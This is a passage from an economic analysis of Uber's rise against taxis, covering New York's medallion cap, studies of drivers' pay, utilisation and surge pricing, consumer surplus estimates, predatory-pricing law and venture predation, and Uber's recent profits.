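Taxi owners also benefited from the cap on cabs. Each new cab would have taken some of their surplus, so they had good reason to defend the cap. Ninety per cent of yellow-cab trips in 2014 began in Manhattan, and people elsewhere in the city relied on hire cars that picked them up illegally. When the city created a new class of green taxis to serve those areas, medallion owners were among those who fought it in court. They helped preserve a shortage of cars that Uber was then free to relieve.

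AI companies face no comparable limits. They can change their prices overnight and add as much computing power as they can buy. Where governments restrict the use of Chinese models, they hold back the entrants instead of the incumbents.

### How Uber got round the cap

New York's law distinguished between hailing a cab and arranging a car in advance. Only yellow cabs could pick up people who hailed them in central Manhattan or at the airports. Black cars, which traditionally served business customers, could take only arranged trips, and the city did not limit their number. Uber passengers, even those standing on a street corner, arranged their trips at least a few minutes ahead and paid without cash. The city therefore treated Uber's cars as black cars, under a rule written for company accounts.

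Mayor Bill de Blasio and the city council tried and failed to cap the number of hire cars in 2015, when there were about 60,000. The number had roughly doubled by 2018, when the council stopped most new licences. Hire-car licences then gained a market price too, as the formula predicts. Daus, a former chairman of the taxi commission, reported in *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation* that sellers were asking around $9,000 for one in June 2021, $20,000 six months later and about $28,000 after that. The price rose especially fast after the city ended an exemption for electric cars.

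New York was stricter about drivers than most cities. An Uber driver there needed a licence from the taxi commission, which required a 24-hour course, an exam, a drug test, fingerprinting and a medical examination. The car needed a commercial licence. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used American tax records to measure how much this mattered. In New York, each additional year of Uber's presence raised the rate at which people took up driving by 53% of the average rate. The increase was 65% in cities with no limit on taxi numbers and 78% in other cities with a limit, though the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

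In San Francisco, where Uber could use private drivers without taxi licences, the average number of rides per taxi fell by 65% between 2012 and 2014. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017) cites this figure from the city's transport agency, with the caution that nobody had established a direct link to Uber. New York's 39% fall came later and took about four years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because San Francisco's is an average per taxi and New York's is a total, but they fit the idea that licensing drivers slowed the apps. Licensing did not stop the apps from taking most of New York's rides, since a test that any number of people may pass keeps out far fewer drivers than a cap does.

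Cities such as Phoenix and Minneapolis did not limit the number of taxis, so their taxi companies were free to expand. Abraham and colleagues found that established drivers in such cities still lost income after Uber arrived. Caps on taxi numbers therefore cannot fully explain why taxis lost, although other rules, including those on fares, may have held them back in these cities too.

European courts banned or restricted some of Uber's services. Berger and colleagues doubted that such bans were justified, because they found little sign that Uber had destroyed taxi jobs in America. But they warned against applying American results to other countries.

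### What happened to drivers' pay and jobs

Uber reached American cities at different times, so economists can compare drivers in cities it had entered with drivers in cities it had not. If pay falls by 6% in the first group and rises by 4% in the second, the estimated effect is a relative fall of 10 percentage points, even though pay in the first group fell by only 6%.

Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, used this method and found that established taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to those in other cities, with no significant change in how much the drivers worked. A comparison with bus, tractor and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect, supported the result.

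Their 2017 working paper is better known for a different figure, a rise of almost 50% in self-employed driving. The Oxford Martin School's press release, *New research shows Uber has led to a 10 per cent drop* (2017), presented this as a rise in the number of self-employed drivers, but the paper measured the total hours they worked. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 178%, so it could easily be due to chance. Any rise would include Uber's own drivers, because the survey did not separate them from taxi drivers, so it would be weak evidence of how people already driving taxis fared.

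*Spillover Effects of The Gig Economy* (Daniels, 2023), a preliminary paper, found that employment in taxi and limousine companies fell by 8.7% after UberX arrived and hiring fell by 13.7%, with no detectable change in average earnings. The average may have held steady because the lowest-paid workers left first.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different people. Daniels used payroll records, which cover taxi companies' employees but not the self-employed. In 2010 the industry had about 42,000 employed drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones, so the records miss about four in five drivers. If an employee left a taxi company to drive for Uber, Daniels's data would show a lost job, while a survey of all drivers would show no change. The 2017 paper also stopped in 2015, while Daniels continued to 2019, when Uber was far bigger, and the job losses Daniels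 found grew each year after Uber arrived.

Daniels's method may also overstate Uber's benefit to employment. Its estimate that Uber raised employment across all other industries by 5.5%, or about 4.8 million jobs, is hard to believe, as are the estimated gains in wholesale trade, which has little to do with ride-hailing. If Uber tended to enter cities that were about to grow anyway, the method would make its effect on employment look better than it was in every industry, and the true loss of taxi jobs would be larger than 8.7%.

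Abraham and colleagues came closest to measuring what happened to the original taxi drivers. They used tax records to follow self-employed people who drove in both 2009 and 2010, before Uber had spread, through 2016. Four years after Uber's arrival, low-earning drivers in cities without a cap were 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave the trade in a given year. Drivers who had earned at least $12,000 in 2010 were no more likely to leave, but those who stayed earned about $1,200 a year (almost 7%) less than they otherwise would have. Their expense claims suggest that they also drove more miles, so their pay for the same amount of work may have fallen further. The records include drivers who switched to Uber, and some of the original drivers may have limited their losses by doing so.

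In cities with a cap, the higher earners lost only about a third as much and the low earners lost nothing. In New York, the drivers who stayed earned slightly more than before. This is consistent with the bankruptcies and foreclosures, because under a cap the surplus goes to whoever owns the licence. Drivers who leased their cabs had little of that surplus to lose, and after Uber arrived they had somewhere else to work. Khalifeh reports that by 2026 New York's yellow-cab drivers were taking home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax, and its app drivers up to $54,000. One would expect similar pay, since the same licence has let drivers there do either job since 2016.

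Tax records also cover only a year's income and expenses, not the value of a medallion. An owner-driver who paid $860,000 for one in 2014 could report steady earnings two years later while owing far more than it would sell for.

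## Matching riders and drivers: the advantage that was not a subsidy

Caps on taxi numbers only partly explain Uber's success. Uber's drivers also spent less of their time without a passenger than taxi drivers did, which made each ride cheaper to provide, with or without a subsidy. Critics of the company say rivals could easily copy this advantage. The advantage was also too small to explain Uber's lowest fares.

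### What an empty car costs

A taxi driver looking for passengers can see only as far as the next corner or two, and may turn away from someone waiting one street over. A ride-hailing app receives the location of every free car and every request, so it can send the nearest car. Economists use the term "search friction" for the time and business lost while drivers and passengers look for each other.

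The lost time is expensive because a car and its driver cost about the same per hour whether or not anyone is in the back seat. Utilisation is the share of a driver's working time, or distance, with a paying passenger aboard, so:

cost per hour with a passenger = cost per hour of work ÷ utilisation

If a car and driver cost $30 an hour and utilisation is 50%, each hour with a passenger costs $30 ÷ 0.5 = $60. At 60% utilisation it costs $30 ÷ 0.6 = $50. The fare can fall by a sixth without the driver earning less or an investor paying the difference.

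### How much fuller were Uber's cars?

Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared taxis with UberX in five American cities. Their taxi data varied by city. For New York, they had detailed records of drivers' hours and metered time in 2013. For San Francisco, they used data from one medium-sized fleet, and for Boston, three days of data from card-payment terminals. For Los Angeles and Seattle, they had data only on miles. Uber's research staff supplied the UberX figures, mostly for 2015, and counted drivers as working whenever their app was on.

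| City | Share of | Taxis | UberX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | working time | 32.0% | 46.1% |
| San Francisco | working time | 38.5% | 54.3% |
| New York | working time | 49.5% | 51.2% |
| Los Angeles | miles | 40.7% | 64.2% |
| Seattle | miles | about 39% | about 55% |

Across the five cities, utilisation averaged 38% higher for UberX than for taxis. UberX drivers could therefore have charged 28% less than taxis and had the same hourly revenue (1 − 1/1.38 ≈ 0.28). In Los Angeles, taxis drove 1.46 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, and UberX cars drove 0.56.

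Krueger had earlier co-written a paper that Uber commissioned, but the dates of the data are a bigger concern. Cramer and Krueger thought that using older figures for taxis favoured the taxis, which had faced less competition at the time. This is doubtful for Seattle, where they averaged figures from 2013 and 2014. Taxi utilisation there fell from 45.7% to 32.6% between those years, perhaps because Uber was taking passengers. Against 2013 alone, UberX's lead in Seattle shrinks from 41% to about 21%, and its five-city lead to about a third, enough for a fare 25% below a taxi's. San Francisco's taxis were losing rides too, so their 2013 figure may also be low. Some of the gap may therefore be a result of Uber's success rather than a cause. The data also understate how busy Uber's drivers were, because Uber could not see when they were carrying Lyft passengers and counted them as empty.

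Cramer and Krueger suggested four reasons for the gap:

- The app matched drivers with passengers better than street hailing or two-way radio did.
- Uber had more cars in most cities than any one taxi company, so its nearest car was likely to be closer.
- A taxi that took someone outside the area of its licence often could not pick up a passenger there, and had to return empty.
- Uber's drivers chose their own hours, and its fares rose at busy times, so the number of cars followed demand more closely.

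They could not measure how much each reason contributed. But they found that UberX drivers who worked at least seven hours in a day had nearly the same utilisation as those who worked less, so longer shifts alone are unlikely to explain why taxi drivers did worse.

### Why New York was different

New York's taxis were already occupied for almost as much of the time as UberX cars, probably because Manhattan is dense enough that an empty cab usually does not have to go far before somebody hails it.

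Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz (2019), in *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market*, tested this with a simulation model like the one Igami used for the disk drive industry. They used records of every yellow-cab trip in 2011 and 2012. Cabs spent an average of 5 to 16 minutes looking for the next passenger, depending on the time of day, while the average trip lasted 12 minutes.

They then simulated a dispatcher that sent each passenger the nearest free cab within a mile. With no new medallions, trips rose by 12% and cabs spent 9% less time searching for passengers. Drivers earned more per hour and so worked more, which put almost 10% more cabs on the road at any time. Issuing 10% more medallions without changing the matching raised trips by only 8%. The gain from dispatching depends on one system serving the whole city, since competing systems leave each passenger with fewer cars nearby.

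To measure the effect of density, Fréchette and colleagues spread the same potential passengers and cabs over three times the area. Under street hailing, trips fell by 56% and waits nearly doubled. With the dispatcher, trips were only 6% below those of the real, denser city. When the streets were full of cabs, however, hailing could be quicker, because their dispatcher committed a passenger to a free car some distance away even if an occupied one nearby was about to become free.

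The same pattern appears within New York. *Density of demand and the benefit of Uber* estimates that Uber's arrival was worth $0.10 a ride to passengers in the densest parts of the city and more than $1.00 in the least dense. Better matching therefore explains little of Uber's success in Manhattan, where medallion taxis were concentrated, but more of it in the outer boroughs and most other American cities.

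New York could also have reduced its search frictions by changing how it set taxi fares. Under fixed fares, empty cabs gather in some areas while people in others cannot find one. Nicholas Buchholz estimated in *Spatial Equilibrium, Search Frictions, and Dynamic Efficiency in the Taxi Industry* (2022) that such frictions left 53,000 people unable to find a cab on a typical weekday. He also estimated that simple changes to the fare structure could have added up to 49,000 trips a day, about as many as perfect matching at any given moment. In this model, the officials who set the fares could have done much of what an app could do for taxi passengers.

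### Surge pricing and the wild goose chase

When requests in an area exceeded the number of available cars, Uber multiplied its normal fare, a practice known as surge pricing. The higher fare led some people to wait or travel another way, and encouraged more drivers to work. Many passengers saw this as profiteering, and one competitor, Gett, advertised that it never used surge pricing.

An app needs some way of limiting demand because its cars must drive to their passengers. A taxi that someone hails in the street is already there. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, showed what can go wrong when too few cars are free. The nearest one is then far away, and while it drives to its passenger it cannot serve anyone else. The number of trips a fleet can complete is:

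trips per hour = cars not waiting for a request ÷ hours per trip, including the drive to the passenger

Suppose a fleet has 100 cars and the average ride takes 15 minutes. Suppose also that the drive to the passenger takes twice as long when only a quarter as many cars are free, as simple geometry suggests.

| Free cars | Drive to passenger | Total time per trip | Trips per hour | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
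| 16 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 252 | 63% |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 230 | 58% |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 35 minutes | 170 | 42% |

In the last row almost every car is busy, but the fleet carries a third fewer passengers than in the first. Drivers earn less because they spend so much time driving unpaid to distant pick-ups, which Castillo and colleagues call wild goose chases. Some drivers go home, which leaves even fewer cars for the people still waiting.

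They found the pattern in records of Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. Once the supply of free cars fell below the level at which their theory predicted trouble, pick-up times, cancellations and unserved requests rose steeply. Knoepfle worked for Uber, which had an interest in defending surge pricing, but the mechanism follows from the distances between cars and riders and would affect any company that dispatches cars this way.

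Uber could have avoided wild goose chases by charging one high fare at all hours. Castillo and colleagues calculated that this fare would have to be higher than the fare under surge pricing in about 92% of the hours of the week. Surge pricing therefore raises fares slightly in a few hours and allows much lower fares in the rest. A company can also refuse to send cars beyond a certain distance, but passengers then have to queue without knowing when a car will come. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the version of the study published in 2025, acknowledges that some changes to the matching algorithm can also prevent wild goose chases.

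The benefit of surge pricing over a uniform fare is modest in money terms. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2020) estimated that it raised the total welfare of riders, drivers and Uber by 1.59% of gross revenue. Riders gained 5.25% of gross revenue, so drivers and Uber together must have lost.

### What riders gained

Economists measure passengers' gains by consumer surplus, the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they paid. If 100 people take a ride for $10, and 90 would still have taken it at $12, those 90 gain at least $2 each. Estimating the total requires knowing how many people would still ride at much higher fares, which companies rarely charge.

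Surge pricing provided that information, though not directly. Fares surge when many people badly want a ride, such as in heavy rain, so simply comparing busy and quiet times would make passengers look less sensitive to price than they are. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, avoided this problem by using the way Uber rounded its surge multiplier. Uber calculated the multiplier to several decimal places but charged in steps of a tenth. A passenger whose calculated multiplier was 1.249 paid 1.2 times the normal fare, and one whose multiplier was 1.251 paid 1.3 times, although conditions on the street were practically the same.

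At this step the fare rose by 8.3% and requests fell by about 3%. Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison at the other steps, using about 48 million searches for UberX rides in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco in the first half of 2015. After allowing for the slightly shorter waits that came with higher fares, they found that a 1% higher fare reduced requests by only 0.55% on average.

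From these responses they estimated how many passengers would have paid each higher fare, up to 4.9 times the normal one, and assumed that nobody would have paid more than that. The total surplus came to $2.88 billion in the four cities in 2015, or about $1.57 for every dollar passengers spent at normal fares. If UberX riders elsewhere gained as much per dollar, the U.S. total was $6.76 billion.

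Two of the five authors worked for Uber, but the estimate's main weakness is that it measures decisions made within a minute or so. Someone waiting outside with the app open has few alternatives, but over several months that person could switch to Lyft, learn the bus routes or buy a car. Cohen and colleagues therefore compare their estimate to the loss if Uber unexpectedly stopped working for a day, which they put at about $18 million. Wansley and Weinstein report that Bill Gurley, an investor who sat on Uber's board, wrote in 2014 that Uber's customers were highly sensitive to price. The estimate and Gurley's claim can both be right if riders accept an occasional high fare but change their habits when fares stay high.

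The estimated gain to riders is smaller when it accounts for their alternatives to Uber. Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, modelled New Yorkers' choices between Uber, Lyft, taxis and public transport, and found a gain of 72 cents per dollar spent, less than half of Cohen and colleagues' figure. Even this smaller gain does not show that Uber was more efficient than taxis, because investors paid for part of it.

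### Could taxis have copied it?

Wansley and Weinstein argue that Uber never had a lasting cost advantage. They draw on a 2017 article by the transport consultant Hubert Horan, who listed a taxi company's main costs as drivers' pay, fuel, vehicles, maintenance, insurance and dispatching. They argue that technology could reduce only the cost of dispatching. Horan thought even this saving was smaller than the cost of developing Uber's software and running the company. Uber's drivers also bought and insured their cars individually, while a taxi fleet could negotiate discounts.

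The list of costs misses the effect of utilisation. An app spreads the cost of a driver's hour over more passengers, even though it does not make the hour itself cheaper. Horan's point about overheads is stronger, because Cramer and Krueger compared only how fully the cars were used. A full comparison has to include the cost of the software and the staff behind it.

Wansley and Weinstein also argue that competitors could get the same savings. Lyft had a similar app, and some taxi companies soon developed their own. Wyman (2017) pointed out in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* that one vehicle can take passengers from the street, a taxi stand, a phone call or an app. Airlines had moved to internet booking without any change in the structure of their industry. In 2022 Uber agreed with some New York taxi companies to offer their cabs on its app.

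This is convincing about Lyft, but an app gave taxi companies only one of Cramer and Krueger's four advantages, and the others were much harder to copy. Taxi companies were still smaller than Uber and still had to obey the rules on where they could pick people up. New York drivers who leased a cab by the shift had to take it for twelve hours, so they could not work only the busy hours. Where the city fixed the meter, a taxi app could not raise fares to prevent wild goose chases.

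Uber could thus provide rides more cheaply than taxis without having any advantage over Lyft. When two companies have the same low costs, competition tends to make them pass the saving on to passengers instead of keeping it as profit. Better matching may still have saved money even though, as Wansley and Weinstein rightly say, it did not protect Uber from competition.

### How much of the low fare does matching explain?

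In 2014 Uber advertised UberX as 50% cheaper than a taxi. Cramer and Krueger's average supports a cut of 28%. Some of the remaining gap could come from UberX drivers not needing a medallion. Fréchette and colleagues' figures imply that a New York taxi driver took in about $364 per shift and paid $112 of it, or 31%, to lease the cab and its medallion. UberX drivers did not pay this lease, but they had to provide a car and give Uber a commission, which Cohen and colleagues put at no more than about 25%.

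The table applies these figures to a journey that costs $20 by taxi. It compares what taxi and UberX drivers would take in over the same working time, assuming that an UberX driver carries 38% more passengers.

| | Taxi | UberX, 28% cheaper | UberX, 50% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare for the journey | $20.00 | $14.50 | $10.00 |
| Driver's takings over the same time | $20.00 | $20.00 | $13.80 |
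| Lease or commission | $6.15 | $5.00 | $3.45 |
| Left for the driver | $13.85 | $15.00 | $10.35 |
| Costs still to pay | fuel | fuel and car | fuel and car |

At a fare 28% below the taxi's, the UberX driver keeps slightly more than the taxi driver but has to pay for a car, so the two might earn about the same. At half the taxi fare, the UberX driver keeps a quarter less than the taxi driver, even before paying for the car. Yet Wansley and Weinstein say that drivers at the time seemed to earn more with Uber than in a taxi. If so, Uber's investors must have been making up the difference through bonuses.

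The calculation is rough because it applies New York's lease to an average of five cities and ignores whether Uber's commission covered the company's costs. It still suggests that in a typical city Uber could have undercut taxis by about a quarter without a subsidy, but not by half. In New York, where UberX's utilisation was only 3.5% higher than the taxis', better matching could justify a fare cut of about 3%. Any larger discount there had to come from avoiding the medallion lease, from drivers accepting lower pay, or from investors' money.

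## Selling below cost: subsidy, predatory pricing and recoupment

Uber's fares were low partly because it matched drivers with riders better and didn't need taxi medallions, and partly because investors subsidized them. The investors may have been paying to introduce a new service, as shops do with opening discounts, or to ruin Uber's competitors. Economists call a price predatory when a company sets it below cost to drive competitors out and intends to charge more once they have gone. The plan pays off only with recoupment, meaning that later profits make up for the earlier losses. By 2026 Uber was making steady profits that had probably not yet made up for its losses, though its earliest investors had made billions.

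### Why economists doubted that it works

In predatory pricing, a company first sells below its own cost, driving out competitors that cannot bear similar losses. It then raises its price above what competition would have allowed and recoups its losses from the extra profit.

John McGee, an economist of the Chicago School, argued in 1958 that a sensible company would rarely try predatory pricing. He had searched the court record of the case against Standard Oil and found no evidence that it had driven out competitors this way. In Wansley and Weinstein's account of his reasoning, the predator usually loses more than its victims because it sells more. A company with 75% of the market sells three times as much as all its competitors together, so if everyone loses $2 on each sale, it loses three times as much as they do. Its losses grow as it wins more customers.

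The victims can also close for a while and reopen when prices rise. If they never return, the high prices will attract newcomers unless something keeps them out. McGee added that a rich company could instead buy its competitors and start earning monopoly profits at once.

In 1971 Roland Koller, another sceptic, examined 26 federal cases that the accusers had won and found real attempts at predation in only seven. Four of those attempts had succeeded, three of them through a merger or collusion. Koller conceded that predation might be rare because it was illegal. Later research found that Standard Oil had in fact priced below its costs.

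McGee's objections apply only partly to Uber and the taxis. Uber could hardly have bought out its competitors, since New York's roughly 13,000 medallions would have cost more than $11 billion at the average price in October 2014. Uber was also small at first, so its early losses were small too. But taxis can come back, because a medallion survives its owner's bankruptcy. The nearly 3,000 medallions that New York owners had in storage in late 2025 could return to use if the apps' fares rose far enough.

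### When it can pay

McGee assumed that everyone in the market knew everyone else's costs. From the early 1980s, economists built models without this assumption and found several ways in which predatory pricing could be rational.

A company can pretend to have found a cheaper way of working and then cut its price sharply. Competitors who believe the claim will leave the market, because they cannot expect to win a price war against a company with lower costs. It was hard to tell how far Uber's low fares reflected lower costs and how far they reflected subsidy. On a journey that cost $20 by taxi, better matching could justify about $5.50 of the $10 discount that Uber advertised in 2014, but a taxi owner could see only the full discount. As a private company, Uber did not have to publish accounts that would have shown how much of the discount its investors were paying for.

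A price war can also cut off a competitor's funding. Lenders see that the competitor is losing money but cannot tell whether the cause is the price war or bad management, so they stop lending. In Sacramento in the 1980s, a well-funded newcomer built a cable television network and began looking for customers. The established company cut its prices drastically, the newcomer's backers refused to provide more money, and the newcomer left the market.

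Reputation can make a price war worthwhile even if a company never earns back its losses in the market where it fought. Suppose it loses $50 million fighting a newcomer in one city. If this frightens newcomers away from ten other cities, where competition would have cost it $10 million each, the company comes out $50 million ahead. Uber's willingness to lose money did not frighten off Lyft, DiDi or Grab, which all had wealthy investors.

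Most economists now accept that predatory pricing can be rational. Finding real companies that have done it has been harder.

### The recoupment condition

A dollar lost today costs more than a dollar earned in ten years' time is worth, because the company could have invested it in the meantime. Both sides of the sum therefore have to be discounted to the same date. Predatory pricing pays if:

sum of [loss in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] < sum of [extra profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

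Here r is the yearly return that investors require, and t is the number of years since the plan began. The loss is the profit the company gives up by pricing so low. The extra profit is what it earns above what it would have earned if its competitors had stayed in business.

Suppose a company loses $3 billion a year for five years and its investors require 10%. By the end of the fifth year, the first year's loss has grown to $4.39 billion, the second to $3.99 billion, and the five together to $18.3 billion. To repay this, the company needs one of the following:

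- $18.3 billion × 0.10 = $1.83 billion of extra profit a year for ever
- $4.83 billion a year for five years, if new competitors then end the high margins

Barriers to entry therefore matter a great deal, because if newcomers can arrive within five years, the company must earn more than two and a half times as much each year as it would if they never came. Investors who see only an even chance of success, and expect nothing back if the plan fails, need twice these amounts.

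Kaplow (2018), in *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis*, points out that companies also expect to recoup legitimate investments, such as introducing a product at a low price or selling cheaply while they learn to make something more efficiently. A good prospect of recoupment therefore cannot show that a low price was predatory. A poor prospect is not conclusive either, because a promotional offer would make no more sense than predation if the company could not expect to earn the money back.

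### What the courts decided

American courts were once sympathetic to companies that complained of predatory pricing, but in 1986 the Supreme Court wrote that such schemes were "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". In 1993 it set the test that still applies, in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. The plaintiff must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost, and that the seller had a real prospect of recouping its losses. By one count, plaintiffs won no federal case in the six years after the ruling, though some have since won or obtained large settlements. European Union law does not require plaintiffs to prove that the seller could recoup its losses, although courts there may consider the question.

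The choice of cost measure can decide a case. The company from the first section that charges $12 a ride, with a marginal cost of $8 and an average cost of $14, loses money but passes a test based on marginal cost. Only the company that charges $7 fails. A ride-hailing company deals with both passengers and drivers, so the calculation also has to include what it pays drivers. If a passenger pays $10 and the driver receives $11 with bonuses, the company loses a dollar before paying for software or staff.

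Philadelphia's taxi association and 80 taxi companies accused Uber of attempted monopolisation, but a federal appeals court rejected the case in March 2018. The owners told the court that a medallion was worth $545,000 on average just before Uber arrived in October 2014 and $80,000 two years later, according to a summary in Gibbons Law Alert's *No Harm to Competition*. Across the city's 1,610 medallions, that is a loss of about $750 million. Some 1,200 taxi drivers had left for Uber, and those who stayed were earning 30% less. Judge Rendell (2018), in *Philadelphia Taxi Association, et al v. Uber Technologies Inc*, described the case as a protest against Uber's entry into the market. The court held that the owners had shown harm to their own businesses but none to competition, as the law firm Mintz (2018) explains.

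Flywheel Taxi, a San Francisco cab company, complained that Uber set fares below cost and covered the difference from a $25 billion "war chest" of investors' money. Flywheel lost in federal court one day after Uber defeated predatory pricing claims in a California state court, according to Competition Policy International's *Uber Dodges Predatory Pricing Suit*.

Sidecar, which had used private drivers before Uber did, got further with its antitrust suit against Uber, whose pricing it blamed for putting it out of business. A judge in San Francisco, Joseph Spero, dismissed its complaint in January 2020, partly because it had not said enough to show that Uber had market power. Sidecar's amended complaint alleged that Uber had consistently priced below cost for both riders and drivers, in the hope that the winner would take the whole market, according to Law Street Media's *Court Rules that Uber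 Must Face Antitrust Suit*. Spero let this complaint proceed in May 2020, as Stempel (2020) reported for Reuters, but he decided only that the accusation was plausible enough for Sidecar to try to prove it.

The difference between these cases makes some sense, because competition law protects customers from having too few companies to choose from, not any particular company from a cheaper one. The Philadelphia owners described a market that had just gained a competitor, while Sidecar described one that had lost Sidecar and in which Uber was making it harder for smaller companies such as Lyft to compete.

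### Profiting without recoupment

Wansley and Weinstein think courts and economists have been looking for recoupment in the wrong place. In what they call venture predation, investors fund a start-up to sell below cost, the start-up takes a dominant share of the market, and the early investors then sell their shares to people who believe it will recoup its losses. The early investors profit whether or not it does.

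Venture capital fund managers have strong reasons to have their start-ups sell below cost. They typically keep 20% of a fund's profits, and a fund usually lasts ten years, which leaves a start-up five or six years to grow before they have to sell the fund's stake. Most of their start-ups fail or grow slowly, so one or two must grow enormously to make up for the rest. Selling below cost is a quick way to grow, and it doesn't require a better product.

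Uber is their main example. It raised about $24 billion privately and lost at least $3 billion from its operations in each of the three years before it went public in 2019. Executives told prospective shareholders to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25% once "competitive pressures" had subsided. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, invested $9 million in Uber in 2011, sold $900 million of its shares in 2018, and made a total return of about $5.8 billion. Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, sold $1.4 billion of shares at around the same time as Benchmark's sale. Public investors bought in at a valuation of $82.4 billion, which fell to $69.7 billion by the end of the first day's trading.

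On this account, the early investors get their money when the company goes public, and the pressure to raise prices falls on whoever holds the shares afterwards. Axios expects AI companies to raise their prices at the same stage.

Wansley and Weinstein give two more examples that ended worse. WeWork, which rented out shared offices, raised over $12 billion and opened branches beside its competitors' buildings, sometimes offering their tenants months of free rent. Private investors valued it at $47 billion by 2019, but its plan to go public fell apart that year after it disclosed its finances. Bird, which rented out electric scooters, lost $9.66 for every $10 it took in and never drove out its main competitors. Its founder sold $44 million of shares in 2018, about a year after starting the company.

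### Was it really predation?

Wansley and Weinstein argue that later investors need not be foolish to buy, because the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. In 2014 Thompson, the Stratechery writer, thought Uber was heading for monopoly power because customers would settle on one app rather than compare prices for every ride. In early 2015 Uber had more than 90% of the American ride-hailing market, and it lost much ground to Lyft only after a series of scandals in 2017 and 2018. Even a small chance of a monopoly can be worth a great deal. If investors see a 20% chance that a company will be worth $400 billion, and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing, they can reasonably pay $80 billion for it, which is about what Uber fetched.

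This is a good answer, but it weakens the suggestion that early investors profit by misleading later ones. Uber disclosed its losses in documents it published a month before the share sale. People who bought anyway were taking a risk, and the low first-day price suggests that many others chose not to buy.

Investors could also object that Uber's motives were innocent. Drivers and passengers will each join an app only if the other group is there, so a new app has to pay one group or both at first. Wansley and Weinstein accept this but argue that the payments should end once enough people have joined. Uber continued them for years and aimed them at Lyft. It created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying nearby drivers, tracked which of its own drivers also worked for Lyft, and offered those drivers bonuses.

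These tactics are the best evidence that Uber intended to weaken Lyft, but they do not prove that it expected to drive Lyft out. Lyft was also spending investors' money, and lost $978 million from its operations in the year before it went public. Uber told prospective shareholders that it would generally match competitors' discounts and bonuses even at a loss, and would need to spend less if they stopped. Two companies can keep each other's prices below cost for years because neither dares to stop first, which is expensive for their investors but benefits passengers while it lasts.

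The evidence about taxis points even less clearly to predation. Uber's executives fought Lyft harder than they fought the taxis, whose fares were fixed by law. Taxi owners would still have lost customers to an app that charged 28% less and covered its costs, though probably more slowly than they did to Uber.

A last objection is that the theory does not require venture capital, since a private equity firm or an eccentric billionaire could fund the same strategy. Wansley and Weinstein agree, but think few other investors would tolerate such losses. People also expect start-ups to lose money, so their losses arouse less suspicion.

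They would like courts to abandon the recoupment requirement, or at least to accept proof that investors bought shares because they expected recoupment. The second proposal would cover a company like Uber, but it could also cover many honest ones, because anyone who buys shares in a loss-making company expects it to earn the money back somehow. Kaplow's warning that competition law can discourage useful price cuts applies here.

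### Where Uber's profits come from

Uber and Lyft fares rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, according to a CNBC report that Wansley and Weinstein cite. A $10 fare would have become $19.20, almost the price of the $20 taxi journey in the earlier example. This looks like the second step of predatory pricing, but CNBC attributed the increase to a shortage of drivers, and Uber still had an operating loss of $1.8 billion in 2022. Much of the increase must have gone to replacing subsidies or meeting higher costs.

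Uber first reported a quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2023. Operating profit is a better guide than net profit, which also includes tax and changes in the value of Uber's stakes in other companies. Reuters' *Uber Q3 revenue beats* (2025) reports that net profit was $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but that $4.9 billion of this was a tax benefit. A year later net profit was $512 million, although operating profit had risen by 30%.

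The table compares the third quarters of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2024 figures come from Fortune (2024) and the 2026 figures from secwatch.observer. The 2025 figures are approximate, calculated from secwatch.observer's growth rates.

| Third quarter | Gross bookings | Operating profit | Profit as a share of bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $41 billion | $1.06 billion | 2.6% |
| 2025 | about $50 billion | about $1.1 billion | 2.2% |
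| 2026 | $59.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 2.3% |

Uber's bookings grew by 46% in two years and its operating profit by 32%, so the extra profit came from doing more business, not from keeping more of each fare. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber made about 34 cents on an average trip or delivery costing the customer roughly $14.60. One-off costs can distort a single quarter, but adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, rose only modestly over the year, from about 4.6% of bookings in 2025 to 5.0% in 2026.

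Uber passes most of each booking on to drivers, restaurants and shops, so it is fairer to compare the promised 25% with profit as a share of Uber's own revenue, which was $14.8 billion. Operating profit was about 9% of revenue and adjusted EBITDA about 20%. Uber has come fairly close to the promise on adjusted EBITDA, the more flattering measure.

Lower pay for drivers may have helped, since Uber cut their bonuses on its way to profitability, but it is less likely to explain the most recent growth. Uber's revenue, which is roughly what it keeps from bookings, fell from about 27% of bookings in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later, although accounting changes can also move this ratio. Szumski reports that expensive fuel has contributed to a shortage of drivers outside the United States, which makes it harder for Uber to cut their pay.

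Delivery accounts for much of the growth. Its bookings rose 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 18% for rides, and groceries and other shopping did particularly well. Uber also sells advertising in its apps, but its headline results do not show how much profit comes from it.

Uber has shown more restraint in its ride business than one would expect of a monopoly. According to Fintool, a financial data service, the business's operating profit grew by only 5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 because Uber held back its margins to pay for cheaper options, such as a discount for passengers willing to wait longer. Uber has a competitor in Lyft, which had about a quarter of the American ride-hailing market in 2023, and many riders and drivers have both apps. The discounts alone do not prove that Uber faces competition, because a company with no serious rival might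 also offer them to attract people who would otherwise stay at home.

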